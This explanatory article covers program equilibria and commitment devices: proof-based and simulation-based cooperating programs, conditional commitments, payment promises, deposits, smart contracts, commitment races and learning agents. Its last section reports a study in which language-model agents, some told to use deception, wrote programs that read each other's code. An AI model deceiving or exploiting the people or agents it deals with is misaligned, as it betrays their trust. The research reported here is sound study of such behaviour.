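### Programs that tolerate different wording

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published a sturdier program in 2014. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if one can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then S has a proof. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate,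 so S would be true. This argument proves the conditional, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof, which both programs find.

No program can search through every possible proof, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019, as Oesterheld notes, that the method still works with a limit on the length of the proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) raises the harder problem that it may be impossible to prove anything about how a large neural network will behave.

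Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. Otherwise it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the resulting move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which may start another simulation, and so on. Every simulation has a chance *e* of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain always ends. If *e* is 10%, the chain has nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate every time.

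A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. Its average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*, which is less than the 3 from full cooperation if *e* is below one half. But a program that defects only occasionally can do better. If *e* is 40%, always defecting averages 2.6, while a program that cooperates 80% of the time makes Oesterheld's program cooperate 88% of the time and averages about 3.02. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the best reply only if *e* is one third or less.

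Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that, with suitable settings, the simulating program and several proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, so two players can cooperate even if they have not agreed on which of these programs to use. The text-comparing program defects against all of them.

Most of these programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they would get 5 by defecting against it. Barasz and colleagues designed a more prudent version that, before cooperating, also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

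Simulation is harder with three players because each program has two others to simulate, and each of those may start two more simulations. If *e* is 10%, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the programs may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. Such programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the minimum the others can force on them. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

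### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the second commits to choosing the opposite of the first's, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

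One solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the other might place. A shop can still promise to match a fixed price printed in a competitor's advertisement.

In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3 under the payoffs above. A spouse who switched to a tough lawyer, or dropped the lawyer and was aggressive, would get 1. Commitment here is voluntary, because either spouse can go without a lawyer and keep their intentions private.

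Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game with a finite number of actions, a suitable set of conditional commitment devices makes every feasible pair of payoffs an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure against the other's most hostile play. In repeated games, players can sustain the same range of outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them, a result called a "folk theorem" because many specialists knew it before anyone published it. With conditional commitments, the players need to play only once.

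The theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because the players' contracts can also jointly run a lottery. Suppose two players each decide whether to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Players who randomise separately can average at most 3.125 each, but a coin toss to decide who fights would give each 5 on average. The contracts can reproduce this coin toss if each includes a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added and any whole part is dropped. Player 1 fights if the result is below one half, and player 2 fights otherwise. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the odds.

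The theorem allows so many outcomes that it cannot predict which one will occur. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is the deal that gives one player 1.2 and the other 4.2. Players who prepare different contracts may fail to cooperate, like negotiators who make incompatible final demands. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with countless contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both parties sign it. They expect people to settle on the same contract by talking first.

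Private information further limits conditional commitments to outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know, according to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information conditionally, so a player could reveal a weakness only to a program bound not to exploit it.

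### Promising to pay

Players can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Suppose only player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma can do this, and commits to defecting and to paying 1.1 to player 2 for cooperating. Player 2 cooperates, because cooperating brings 1.1 and defecting brings 1. Player 1 keeps 3.9, so the value of commitment is 2.9, although the two players together get 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

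Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied leaders who can commit to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. A computer can quickly find the best such commitment against one follower. With two followers the problem is computationally hard, even if the leader has only one action.

If both players can promise payments, full cooperation seems possible. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5 − 2 = 3, no more than cooperating does, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a similar example.

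But player 2 can do better by promising instead to hand back any payment received for cooperating, and to pay 1.1 if player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects. Player 2 then does best to defect whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can see this and cooperates to get the 1.1, so player 2 earns 3.9 instead of 3.

Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that this problem is widespread. If players can promise unlimited payments at the same time, even a game with an efficient equilibrium can end up with only inefficient ones. Geffner and colleagues illustrate the danger with two drivers heading towards each other. The drivers' total payoff is highest if driver 1 swerves and gets 1 while driver 2 goes straight and gets 2. Driver 1 promises to pay 20 to driver 2 if that happens. Swerving would then leave driver 1 with −19, so driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 gets 2 and never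 pays the 20, and driver 2 gets nothing. The promise works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's essay.

Players can limit each promise and spread the promises over several rounds. Everyone sees each round's promises, and the rounds continue only while all players agree. In one game, the only equilibrium gives both players 0, and another outcome gives 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises to pay player 2 another 1 if that outcome is played, so player 1 ends up with 4 and player 2 with 3. If player 1 skips a round, both return to the equilibrium and get 0. No single promise is large enough to destroy that equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains credible.

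The order of the promises can also matter. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies an adviser and a decision-maker, such as a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is faulty and a customer deciding whether to buy it. Each can promise to pay the other, for example through a refund or a tip. If both commit at once, their total payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the adviser commits first, the total never falls below what the best fixed decision would bring, but the best possible result may be out of reach. If the decision-maker commits first, the best possible result can always be reached, but some equilibria may be worse than any in the game without payments.

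### Deposits and smart contracts

A player can also back a commitment with a deposit, which they lose if they break it. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma leaves 2.5 with a trusted third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2.5 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector brings −1.5 instead of 0, so both players cooperate. But if only one player left a deposit, that player would cooperate and get 0 while the other got 5. The contract should therefore take effect only if both players pay, and return the money otherwise. A player who signs then loses nothing if the other refuses, and gets 3 instead of 1 if the other signs too.

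Larger groups can use the same kind of clause. American states that join the National Popular Vote compact agree to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. The agreement takes effect only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined, so no state has to change its system alone.

In 2018 Reischmann and Oechssler proposed a mechanism in which each person agrees to contribute if enough others do. Suppose five people can each pay 10 towards a project, and every payment is worth 5 to each of the five. Someone who pays alone loses 5, but if all pay, each gains 15. If each person agrees to pay only if all five do, anyone who refuses misses out on the gain of 15. If each requires only three contributors, one person can refuse, let the other four pay, and gain 20. Requiring all five to contribute therefore prevents free-riding but lets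 one person stop the project.

An institution can reward people who keep commitments instead of punishing those who break them. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated population of 100 firms, where pairs of firms gained by choosing different technologies. Firms could first join an agreement to coordinate, and an institution spent a fixed budget on rewards or penalties. Rewards produced more coordination than penalties at every budget. The simulated firms copied those that earned more, which real firms may not do.

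A third party who holds deposits might take a bribe to return them, and the house buyer's bet had the same weakness. A smart contract avoids this problem by replacing the third party with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The program holds the money and releases it under published rules that its owner normally cannot change.

But even these commitments can be reversed. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to take digital currency worth about $50 million. The following month, most of the network switched to a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft. A smart contract also can act only on what is recorded on the ledger, so someone still has to report whether, for example, a builder finished a house.

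Smart contracts can also help one side exploit the other. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money would accept 1 out of 10. But before the offer arrives, the responder could lock 10 in a smart contract that gives the money away if they accept less than 9. The proposer would then do best to offer 9. If the proposer had already published a contract that forfeits 10 for offering more than 1, the responder would do best to accept 1. The player whose contract appears first gets 9, whoever makes the offer. A contract that can read later contracts could also commit its owner to refuse every deal if the other side tries to bind itself.

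### Races to commit first

If the first side to commit gets the larger share, both sides have a reason to hurry and may bind themselves before they understand the situation. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019.

In a constructed example, two players will divide 10. If both wait until they know the facts, they split it equally. A player who rushes can commit to demanding 8 while the other waits. One time in five, the facts make that demand impossible to meet, and both get nothing. If both rush, their demands conflict and both get nothing.

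| | Player 2 rushes | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 rushes | 0, 0 | 6.4, 1.6 |
| Player 1 waits | 1.6, 6.4 | 5, 5 |

Each player does better by rushing if the other waits, and by waiting if the other rushes. If neither has a reason to be the one who waits, each rushes about 47% of the time. Each then averages a payoff of 3.4 instead of 5, and their demands clash more than a fifth of the time. Faster ways of committing do not help, because both players have them.

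One defence is to commit visibly to ignoring hasty demands. If player 2 is bound to reject any demand above 5 that player 1 makes before the facts are known, player 1 gains nothing by rushing. This is also an early commitment, but both players can make it and still split the 10. It works only if player 1 learns of it before rushing. In Tennenholtz's model the problem doesn't arise, because all players submit their programs at the same time.

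### Agents that learn to commit

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested whether programs would learn the value of conditional commitment. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the joint plan. If all accept, the system enforces it; otherwise, each agent acts freely.

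The test included a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. Across ten training runs, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. Without an agreement, they learned to defect, which gave each a reason to accept. Agents trained without commitment ended up defecting. So did agents that could offer each other payments, because they failed to find a contract that both would accept.

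Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which one player gains 2 and the other loses 1 whenever their moves differ in a certain way. No single round allows a deal that benefits both players. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, so each gained 1 over every two rounds.

In groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents who could contribute to a common pool, more than 99% of the joint plans won everyone's agreement. For these groups, training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely, so some of the success came from the design. The system also enforced every agreement perfectly, so the results show that agents can learn to use a reliable commitment device, but not how they would cope with an unreliable one.

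Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models, which can read and write programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

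They then had agents based on the open model Kimi K2 write programs that played ten rounds against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After each match, the agents saw the results and the opponent's program, and could rewrite their own program. A run lasted ten matches, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

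The agents that used deception did not substantially outperform their opponents, and the cooperative agents did only moderately worse than the others. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match. After that they relied more on the opponent's past behaviour and became simpler and closer to tit for tat. They could do this because each match had ten rounds. Tennenholtz studied one-round games, where there is no past behaviour to respond to, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

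Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game, where players collected coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over whatever the starting mix.
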